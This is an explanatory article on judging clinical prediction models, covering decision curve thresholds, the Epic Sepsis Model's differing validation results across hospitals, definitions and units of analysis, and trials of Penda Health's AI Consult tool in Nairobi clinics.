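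Vickers and colleagues (2019) attribute a failure in this study to a model that underestimated the risk of cancer, as in the first calibration example. The high prevalence also made it hard for the calculators to beat biopsying everyone. To do so at a 10% threshold, a calculator has to pick out a group in which fewer than one man in ten has cancer, when four in ten have it overall. The 867 cancers also include low-grade ones that don't need treatment, and counting their discovery as a benefit favours biopsying everyone. A calculator for aggressive cancer alone would therefore face an easier comparison.

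### One mortality model, two decisions

A model can also be good enough for one action and not for another. Advance care planning means talking to patients about the care they would want if they became sicker. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes how Stanford's hospital doctors used a model that predicts death within 12 months to help decide when to have these talks. It cites a survey in which 70% of Californians said they would prefer to die at home, though only 30% of deaths in 2009 happened there. A talk could therefore matter a great deal to a dying patient, and there is usually little harm in having one with a patient the model flagged by mistake.

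Hospice referral is a much bigger step, because patients generally give up treatment aimed at a cure. Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, requires a life expectancy of six months or less. *Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis* reports that doctors often get the timing wrong, and that many patients die within days of referral or live for years afterwards.

*Development of a prognostic model for six-month mortality in older adults* presents PROMPT, which estimates the risk of death within six months for older people in declining health. At a 10% cut-off, PROMPT flagged 83% of those who died. About 23% of the people it flagged died, compared with 5–6% of those it didn't flag. These rates fall on either side of 10%, so a clinic that considers it worthwhile to talk with patients whose risk is at least 10% would do better using PROMPT to choose whom to talk to than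 talking to everyone or no one.

At a 70% cut-off, PROMPT flagged fewer than 1% of those who died, and at most 64% of the people it flagged died within six months. For a doctor who would refer someone to hospice only at a risk of 70% or more, following PROMPT would therefore be worse than referring no one, although this estimate is imprecise because PROMPT flagged so few people. Its developers see potential value for hospice decisions, and they may be right at a lower threshold. The published figures imply that more than 45% of those flagged at a 40% cut-off died, which is enough for a doctor who would refer at a 40% risk.

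*Predicting mortality in patients diagnosed with advanced dementia* describes PRO-MADE, a model that estimates the risk of death within a year. At a 70% threshold, 78% of flagged patients died, compared with 26% of the others. At a 30% threshold, the figures were about 50% and 17%. By Hoessly's rule, PRO-MADE beats both defaults at each threshold, at least in the patients its developers studied.

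### Who sets the threshold

The choice of threshold is subjective, as Vickers and colleagues acknowledge, so they recommend using a range instead of a single figure. In their 2016 paper, a urologist explains his range for deciding whether to do a biopsy. He wouldn't do more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer, so his own threshold is about 10%, though some colleagues might accept 6% or 7%. He rules out thresholds below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. He can't imagine many patients refusing a biopsy at a risk above 20%.

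Vickers and colleagues add that if nobody can say whether a 40% risk is high or low, the model can't guide a decision. That is a good answer to people who want to avoid choosing a threshold, but it doesn't settle who should choose it. A urologist's range of thresholds may not cover patients who fear cancer, or surgery, more than the urologist expects. With regret-based methods, the person making the decision instead states how much they would regret each kind of mistake.

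Another approach is to infer the threshold from what doctors already do. Taseen and Ethier (2021), in *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, compared four models that could alert hospital doctors to discuss care goals with patients nearing the end of life. Under usual care, about 34% of the patients whose preferences doctors had recorded were near the end of life. When the study used that figure to weight false alarms, only two of the models improved on usual care. This test is probably too strict, because 34% is the average risk among the patients doctors chose, and the lowest risk at which they would have acted must be lower.

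### Prevalence, costs and uncertainty

Liu, Wei and Lehmann (2023) object in *Applicability Area* that a decision curve holds prevalence fixed, although it varies between hospitals and even within one. If model B kept the same sensitivity and specificity where only 1% of people had the condition, it would find 8 of the 10 cases in every 1,000 people and raise about 156 false alarms. Its net benefit at a 10% threshold would fall from 0.023 to −0.009, so the hospital would do better without it.

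Liu and colleagues propose a measure that adds up, across all cut-offs, the range of prevalence over which a model beats both defaults. On one diabetes data set, the model that ranked first by this measure ranked 23rd by AUROC. The measure could help a developer who wants to sell to many hospitals, but it also counts prevalences that a particular hospital will never see. A hospital that knows its own prevalence can recalculate net benefit directly, provided the sensitivity and specificity still hold there. Millard and colleagues consider fixed prevalence reasonable when a model is used in the population that supplied its test data. They also warn against averaging net benefit across thresholds, because its scale changes with the threshold.

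The basic formula also leaves out the burden of running the model. To include it, analysts can decide how many people they would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect. If they would accept 30 MRI scans per case, they subtract 1/30, or 0.033, from the net benefit, which would reduce Model B's from 0.023 to −0.010. Staff time and money are harder to express this way, and where the result is close, Vickers and colleagues suggest a full decision analysis that lists the costs and harms separately.

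Researchers agree less about how much statistical uncertainty should matter when choosing whether to adopt a model. Vickers and colleagues argue that someone who has to take one of two buses should take the one that has been faster on average, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (2023) points out that replacing standard care too early can impose unrecoverable costs. The bus comparison fits a calculator that a doctor can easily stop using, but it fits much less well when a hospital has to buy software and retrain its staff. In that case, it makes sense to wait for more data.

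### Common misuses

In *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis*, Vickers (2023) complains that many researchers never name the decision their model is meant to guide. Others plot thresholds as high as 80% for a cancer biopsy, or recommend whichever thresholds make their model perform best. The harms of the action should instead determine the threshold before anyone looks at the results.

*Development and validation of a predictive model for severe radiation-induced esophagitis*, which concerns a painful side effect of lung cancer treatment, uses an "optimal" threshold of 13%, chosen because it gives the highest Youden index. With a well-calibrated model, this method puts the threshold at roughly the prevalence. It therefore weighs false alarms by how common the side effect is, when the weight should depend on how bad the side effect is and what the preventive care involves. The model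 had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or no one at thresholds from about 5% to 35%, so it may still be useful to doctors whose threshold falls in that range.

Researchers also calculate net benefit on the patients they used to build the model, which makes the model look more useful than it is. *Development and external validation of a 90-day mortality prediction model*, a study of comatose patients with sepsis, reports a benefit at thresholds from 20% to 85%, but the curve uses only the 841 patients in the development group. Vickers recommends correcting for this with cross-validation, in which each patient's prediction comes from a model fitted to other patients.

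Even a correct decision curve is a calculation from existing records. It assumes that doctors and patients will act only when the predicted risk is above the threshold, and always when it is, but an anxious doctor may recommend a biopsy when the risk is below it. It also counts every true positive as the gain implied by the threshold, whether or not treatment helped that patient. A positive net benefit is a reason to expect that patients will do better, but researchers still need to follow patients, ideally in a trial, to find out whether they do.

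## A new hospital, a new figure: the record of one sepsis model

A hospital can recalculate a model's PPV and net benefit for its own prevalence only if the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same there, and they often don't. The Epic Sepsis Model is a good example because hundreds of US hospitals have installed it and several research teams have tested it. It warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have sepsis, and early treatment saves lives.

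Published AUROCs for the model range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.94. Its maker, Epic Systems, released a better version in 2022, which explains some of the variation. Much of the rest comes from differences in which patients researchers tested the model on, which scores they counted and how they defined sepsis.

### Internal and external validation

Internal validation means testing a model on held-out patients from the same source as its training data. External validation is harder to pass because a new hospital may have sicker patients, order and record tests differently, or use a different method to decide who had the condition.

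In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on US intensive care records to estimate, every hour, the risk that sepsis would begin within six hours. Its AUROC was 0.84 on held-out US patients and 0.67 on 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. With the alarm threshold set to catch 80% of the hours that preceded sepsis, the model raised an alarm in 25% of the hours recorded for US patients who never developed sepsis, and in 55% for such patients in Berlin.

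The network's inputs included whether each measurement was missing. That can be informative, but its meaning depends on local habits. At one hospital a missing blood test may mean that no doctor was worried, and at another that the ward seldom orders it. The Berlin records also lacked laboratory cultures, so the team inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics, and these labels may account for some of the drop.

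### Version 1 at Michigan

Epic sells the electronic record systems that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it released the first version of its sepsis model, a logistic regression that adds up weighted facts about a patient and gives a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic built it with data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

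*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 2,552 of them with sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and found 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

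That assumes one examination per stay. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that staff would have needed 109 examinations per case if they had re-examined patients every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours. The alert burden, which is the number of true and false alerts that staff must handle, depends on both the model and how often the software may repeat an alert.

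Doctors were already treating most of the patients with sepsis whom the model found. Of these 843 patients, 660 received timely antibiotics and 183 did not. The hospital would have examined about 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment an alert might have hastened. About 40% of the patients with sepsis whom the model missed also lacked timely antibiotics, so the 183 were about a fifth of all those whom an earlier warning could have helped.

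In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the study had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The company said that a cut-off of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one, with fewer false alarms. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

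The reply is fair about the alert burden, but a cut-off of 6 was within the range Epic recommended, and a higher one would have missed more than 67% of cases. The choice of cut-off also can't explain the AUROC, which is calculated without one. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic also denied keeping the model secret, since its customers could see the formula and the accuracy figures. Researchers outside those hospitals couldn't see either, and the 2021 study was the first independent validation its authors knew of.

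### Billing codes as labels

The two sides had also defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had developed the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated each case from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that billing varies between hospitals and that clinicians miss some cases. A model trained this way learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis.

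The Michigan team defined sepsis by clinical signs of infection and organ failure, although one part of its definition also required a diagnosis code. The team dated each case from when the patient met the criteria. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the disagreement was about the definition and timing of sepsis. If so, Epic's 0.76–0.83 and Michigan's 0.63 can both be correct, because they measure performance against different definitions and timings. A hospital that wants earlier treatment needs to know how well the model predicts sepsis under Michigan's definition and timing.

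### Leakage

The timing matters because of leakage, which happens when a model's inputs contain information about the answer that users won't have, or won't need, when they want a prediction. Suppose a doctor suspects at 2:00 that a patient has sepsis and orders antibiotics. The model uses antibiotics as an input, as version 1 did, so its score jumps at 2:15. At 3:00 the patient's test results meet the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluation will credit the model with a warning 45 minutes early, even though the doctor suspected sepsis 15 minutes before the score rose.

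This order of events was normal at Michigan. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 stays there, 4.9% of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The team scored version 1 three times, each time discarding more of the later scores:

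| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 5% in the last row is about what the hospital would get by flagging patients at random. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspects that some of the model's inputs reflect whether clinicians think a patient has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

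Leakage doesn't explain the whole drop in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47. Any model has less to work with early in a stay, when there are fewer test results. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but none of the clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If that drop of 0.09 measures the effect of having less data, the Epic model's dependence on what clinicians had done would explain about 0.06 of its 0.15 drop.

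### Version 2 at four health systems

Version 2 combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each retrained it. An encounter is one hospital stay or emergency visit. For each system, the team found the score cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

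| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Encounters with sepsis** | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| **AUROC** | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| **Cut-off for 60% sensitivity** | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| **Specificity** | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| **PPV** | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| **Median lead time** | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, had the highest AUROC but only the third-highest PPV, because sepsis was rare there. A flag multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 15 at MetroHealth (60% sensitivity divided by a 4% false-positive rate) and by only about 5 in Oregon (60% divided by 12%). But the odds before a flag were 1 to 55 at MetroHealth and 1 to 15 in Oregon, so the odds after a flag were about 15 to 55 at MetroHealth and slightly higher in Oregon, at about 5 to 15. If sepsis were as common at MetroHealth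 as in Oregon, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about half of MetroHealth's flags would be correct.

The model's PPV was only half as high at Michigan as at Emory, even though sepsis was more common at Michigan. The PPV was lower because the model flagged 17% of Michigan's patients without sepsis, compared with 6% of Emory's.

The cut-offs differ just as much. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's cut-off of 14. Epic is right to advise each hospital to set its own.

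Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that begins in hospital. At Emory and MetroHealth, most cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% in Michigan and 44% in Oregon, where large referral centres treat more complicated illnesses. An earlier study of version 1 found a similar pattern across nine hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The model may therefore be least accurate in the hospitals that most need its warnings.

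The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the team excluded anyone who met the sepsis criteria during that time. That removed 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases and 10% of Emory's. Counting them as misses would lower sensitivity to 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. But these patients were already ill on arrival, and many would have had a doctor's attention without an alert.

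### Warning time, and who counts as a case

Lead time is the time from a patient's first score above the cut-off to when the patient meets the sepsis criteria. Researchers calculate it only for the cases the model catches, so a model could have a long lead time and still miss most patients with sepsis. A very long lead time may also mean that the alert came before there was anything for a doctor to find. This may be true of some alerts at MetroHealth, where a quarter of the caught cases had passed the cut-off more than 27 hours before sepsis began.

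Version 2 seems to depend much less on clinicians' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first relevant order, the AUROC fell by only one to three points at each site. In the cases it caught, the model was ahead of clinicians by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

The reference standard still depends on clinicians, however. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If nobody recognised or treated a patient's sepsis, the study counted the patient as not having it and any alert as false, although an early-warning system should find such patients.

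Staff at the four sites also saw the alerts. An alert could prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders could cause the patient to be counted as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because sepsis rates stayed at their earlier levels and the sites had already been using alerts from version 1.

Version 1 kept running in the background, so researchers could compare the two versions on the same patients. Version 2 did better at every site and cut-off. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, so a vendor and a critic could have found figures like 0.83 and 0.63 just by testing the same model in different hospitals.

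### One score per stay or one per prediction

Either version produces nearly 100 scores per patient per day, so researchers have to choose a unit of analysis, which is what they count as one case. It can be a whole hospital stay or a single prediction.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the model per stay and per prediction, using 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, 3.3% of them with sepsis. Version 2 was running silently, recording scores without showing them to staff. Its AUROC was 0.86 per stay but 0.62 per prediction. At a cut-off of 25, PPV was 14.5% per stay, or six false alarms for each true one, and 4% per prediction, or 24 false alarms for each true one.

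To get one score per stay, the team took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score in the whole stay for everyone else. A made-up example with three patients shows what this does:

| Patient | Hour of stay | Score | Did sepsis begin within eight hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A**, who develops sepsis at hour 40 | 10 | 45 | No |
| | 20 | 10 | No |
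| | 36 | 30 | Yes |
| **B**, who goes home at hour 5 | 4 | 6 | No |
| **C**, who stays 60 hours without sepsis | 12 | 28 | No |
| | 36 | 20 | No |

When each hospital stay gets one score, patient A scores 30, B scores 6 and C scores 28. A, the only one with sepsis, scores highest, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. With a cut-off of 25, the model flags A and C, so half of its flags are correct.

When each prediction is counted separately, sepsis followed one score (30) and did not follow the other five. The 30 is higher than four of those five but lower than A's 45 at hour 10, so the AUROC is 0.80. There are now three alerts, and one is correct. The per-stay method had discarded A's false alarm because it fell outside the last eight hours, but the ward staff could not have done so because they didn't know when A's sepsis would begin.

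Patients like B raise the per-stay figure further. In the Boston study, the median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for those with it. Someone who goes home after four hours has only about 16 chances to get a high score. The per-prediction analysis instead compared patients hour by hour and averaged the results. By the second day, only people ill enough to stay remained in the comparison, and among them it is harder to tell who has sepsis.

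Taking the highest score can also lower an AUROC. Do and colleagues found that when patients without sepsis are observed for longer than those with it, they have more chances to reach a high score by luck. After the team shortened those patients' records to match the sepsis cases, the AUROC based on highest scores rose by eight points in Berlin. This effect may also have lowered version 1's figures at Michigan. In the study by Kamran and colleagues, patients with sepsis typically met the criteria five hours after admission, while those without it typically stayed 86 hours.

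### Why the locally trained model held up better

At Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in the same region, the AUROC fell much less when each prediction was scored instead of each encounter. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.89 per encounter and 0.84 per prediction, again with an eight-hour horizon. In the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the AUROC per prediction was 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour horizon.

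The most likely reason is local training. Mass General Brigham had matched each of the model's inputs to its own records and fitted it to about 250,000 of its own encounters. The hospitals in the Boston study used Epic's general version unmodified, and Tuttle and colleagues expect that adapting it would have improved the results.

Some of the gap may come from how the AUROC was calculated. The other two studies pooled predictions from different times and wards. A pooled AUROC includes many comparisons between a patient who is about to develop sepsis and someone waiting in the emergency department with a minor complaint, and the Boston team's hour-by-hour average includes fewer of these. Separating the wards removes only part of this advantage. At Mass General Brigham the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care, all well above 0.62. Measuring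 how much local training helps would require running both versions on the same patients and scoring them the same way.

Per-prediction figures better reflect a nurse's experience if the software alerts her to every high score. At the four health systems, staff would have handled 21 to 35 such alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The per-stay figure is more relevant to a decision made once per stay, such as putting a patient on a watch list, provided the hospital takes into account how the researchers chose the score.

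Many hospitals silence repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff, but this doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They think early false alarms had silenced later, correct ones. If patient A had set off an alert at hour 30, the silence would have lasted until hour 38 and blocked the useful warning at hour 36.

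### Three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues also evaluated the same model on the same 198,494 encounters under three official definitions of sepsis. Staff did not see any of the model's scores.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adult Sepsis Event** | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 1.7 hours | 0.85 | 0.11 |
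| **Sepsis-3** | Clinical research | 2.9% | 4.1 hours | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| **SEP-1** | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 5.8 hours | 0.94 | 0.16 |

A hospital could therefore raise the model's AUROC by nine points by changing only the definition of sepsis. The definitions select different patients and date the start of sepsis differently. The Adult Sepsis Event requires organ failure and several days of antibiotics, but it dates sepsis from the first qualifying event. That can be a culture or an antibiotic soon after arrival, when the model has very little data on the patient. SEP-1 dates sepsis from when the patient has both organ failure and abnormal readings such as a fast pulse or a fever. By then the model has more data, and its inputs include the signs that define a case. These differences probably account for much of the gap.

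The model had its best AUROC under SEP-1 but its best AUPRC under Sepsis-3. Sepsis-3 is the most common of the three definitions, which raises PPV at any given sensitivity and specificity, and the hospitals also used it to train the model. Readers would learn little about either of two models by comparing one's results under SEP-1 with the other's under the Adult Sepsis Event.

### Patients who went home

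The AUROC of 0.89 under Sepsis-3 covers everyone who came to the hospitals. It was only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for about three-quarters of all the sepsis cases.

The reason is the mix of cases. Doctors sent 68% of patients home from the emergency department, and 0.3% of these had sepsis, compared with 10% of those they admitted. In about half of the pairs used to calculate the overall AUROC, one patient had been admitted with sepsis and the other had gone home without it. Most of these pairs are easy to rank because a patient sent home with a sprained ankle, for example, has nearly normal test results. Doctors can tell such patients apart without a model, but they need help finding sepsis among patients who are all ill enough to admit, and the model ranks those patients less well.

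The same effect may help explain why the AUROC was higher at MetroHealth and Emory than at Michigan and Oregon. At MetroHealth and Emory, half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated the check for leakage. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC did not fall when they removed scores recorded after the first order for blood cultures or for intravenous antibiotics. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they removed scores recorded after the first order for lactate, a blood test for patients who may be seriously ill. But the AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests sepsis was more common among the patients in that analysis. If so, the AUROC may have fallen more because these patients were harder to classify than because of leakage.

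### Pooled results and another model

These problems remain when many studies are combined. A team from Northwell Health pooled 22 external validations of Epic's prediction tools, covering 34 sites and 2.3 million patients. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that the sepsis model had an average AUROC of 0.65, below the range Epic had given. Epic responded that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models and pointed to the 2026 validation of version 2 at four health systems.

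That is a good reason not to apply the 0.65 to version 2, but it is less reassuring for hospitals that still use version 1. Epic's response also omits the low PPV and high alert burden that the 2026 study found along with the better AUROCs. Both sides agree that hospitals should test and adapt such a model locally rather than rely on a national average.

A model can also keep its ranking ability at a new hospital. Duke Health built the Sepsis Watch model for its own hospitals in North Carolina. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at every site.

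But the AUPRC, which is roughly the average PPV, was only 0.177 to 0.252. Emergency departments also see many people with minor complaints, so the high AUROC is probably due in part to pairs of patients that are easy to rank, as it was at Mass General Brigham. The study is good evidence that Sepsis Watch can rank emergency patients in a new place, but it doesn't establish that the model would do as well on Summa's wards or that its nurses would find the alerts worth answering.

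### What each figure can support

| Figure | A claim it can support |
|---|---|
| **AUROC of 0.76–0.83**, from Epic | Version 1 was worth testing at other hospitals |
| **AUROC of 0.63**, Michigan | Version 1 ranked patients poorly at one large hospital in 2018–19 |
| **AUROC of 0.47**, before treatment | Version 1 told Michigan's doctors little that they didn't already suspect |
| **AUROC of 0.82–0.92**, four systems | A locally trained version 2 ranks whole encounters fairly well, and better than version 1 |
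| **AUROC of 0.62**, per prediction | Without local training, a single version 2 score is a weak guide to the next eight hours |
| **PPV of 13–26%**, four systems | Most patients flagged by version 2 will not have sepsis, even at sites where it ranks well |

Patient counts are more useful than any AUROC to a hospital deciding whether it has enough staff to respond to alerts. Dutta and colleagues report that the best-balanced cut-off for patients admitted from the emergency department was 18. About ten of every 100 such patients would develop sepsis. At that cut-off, the model would flag 36 of the 100, including seven of the ten, and miss the other three. Doctors and nurses would examine 29 people who did not have sepsis. Whether that is worth their time depends on how many of the seven they would have treated just as early without the alert.

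## From a correct prediction to a better outcome

A sepsis alert does nothing for a patient whom doctors are already treating. Even when the alert comes first, someone has to notice it, believe it if it is right and reject it if it is wrong. They must then be able to act on it, and the action has to help. The made-up figures below follow 100 patients with a dangerous infection through these steps:

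| Step | Share who pass it | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| The model flags the patient | 80% | 80 |
| The alert comes before doctors act on their own | 50% | 40 |
| Someone notices the alert | 90% | 36 |
| They believe it | 75% | 27 |
| They can start treatment | 8 in 9 | 24 |
| Earlier treatment prevents a death | 1 in 8 | 3 |

The model has 80% sensitivity and saves three lives. Raising its sensitivity to 90% would save between three and four. If sensitivity stayed at 80% but the alerts came in time for three-quarters of flagged patients instead of half, the model would save between four and five.

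### Where good advice gets lost

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has had trouble with several of these steps. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check a clinician's notes during a visit and warn of possible mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda now runs the check whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record. Penda also chose a faster model over slower, more capable reasoning models, whose advice might have come too late.

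In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version runs automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert before they can continue. Early tests produced too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the standard for patient histories to stop clinicians from ignoring the alerts.

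Clinicians still have to judge the advice. In a later trial at Penda, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, had a panel of family physicians review 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. Their published counts give this breakdown:

| Panel's view of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
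| **Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate (918)** | 180 | 532 | 206 |
| **Neutral (40)** | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| **Unsafe or inappropriate (42)** | 9 | 16 | 17 |

Clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the good advice and disregarded 22% of it. The panel thought that not following the advice was justified in only 18 of 232 cases. One possible justification is that the patient couldn't afford a test.

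The clinicians also followed 25 of the 42 pieces of bad advice, at least in part. This may be automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny, but the counts can't prove it because some clinicians might have made the same choice without the tool. They rejected bad advice more often than good advice (40% against 22%), so they weren't simply obeying the computer.

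Automation bias can cancel most of the benefit of an accurate model. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 85 of 100 cases and a model is right in 90. Her 85 include eight of the ten cases the model gets wrong. With the model's help, she gets 85 of the other 90 right, up from 77. If she still gets eight of the ten right, her total rises to 93. If she trusts the model too much and gets only two of the ten right, her total is 87, a gain of two cases instead of eight.

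Google's eye-screening tool in Thailand is an early example of problems at other steps. The tool checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. The visits took place over eight months, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. The researchers found that conditions in the clinics affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. A tool like this depends on someone taking a clear photograph, a step that tests on stored images leave out.

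*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening* reports a later study of the tool in Thailand's national screening programme, where its accuracy was 94.7% and 31.5% of patients were referred for further care. But a referral can save a patient's sight only if the patient reaches a specialist and gets treatment. Google says the model has now supported more than 600,000 screenings, though that figure doesn't measure how many people kept their sight.

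### Fewer errors at Penda, but no clear gain for patients

Penda's evidence is unusual because researchers studied both clinicians' decisions and patients' outcomes. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics after Penda gave the second version of AI Consult to about half of its clinicians. Independent physicians who rated visit records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

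That works out at one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. The figures also imply that about 35% of visits without the tool included a diagnostic error and 55% a treatment error. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance.

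The physicians judged written records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Nearly all the authors worked for Penda or OpenAI, which made the underlying model, GPT-4o.

The randomised trial ran from April to July 2025 and appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide most of Penda's care, to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. A treatment failure meant that, within 14 days, a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. The physicians who decided which cases were treatment failures did not know whether the clinician had the tool.

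Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After the team adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). That is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients (interval from 13 fewer to one more).

It may seem odd that the raw figures slightly favour working without the tool while the adjusted figures favour the tool. The likely reason is that the two groups' patients came from different clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. A made-up example shows how this can reverse a result:

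| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinic A** | 90 failures in 3,000 patients (3%) | 40 in 1,000 (4%) |
| **Clinic B** | 15 failures in 1,000 patients (1.5%) | 60 in 3,000 (2%) |
| **Both** | 105 failures in 4,000 patients (2.6%) | 100 in 4,000 (2.5%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but this doesn't show in the totals because most of the tool's patients are at the clinic with more failures. The adjusted result is therefore the better guide to the Penda trial, though its interval is still consistent with no effect.

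The written decisions did improve. In the 2,000 visits the panel reviewed, the odds that it found the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. But the trial found no clear change in whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics, or in how often officers diagnosed high blood pressure and began to treat it. The software also let officers copy suggestions into the record, so a better written plan may not always have reflected a better decision.

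### Could the trial have missed a benefit?

The trial could easily have missed a modest reduction in treatment failures, because Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving, from 2% to 1%. The 2025 study gives little reason to expect such a large reduction. Suppose that 550 of every 1,000 visits include a treatment error and that the tool prevents 72 of these errors. If treatment errors caused all 20 failures per 1,000 visits, and every error was equally likely to cause one, the tool would prevent only two or three failures, compared with the 10 that the trial was designed to detect.

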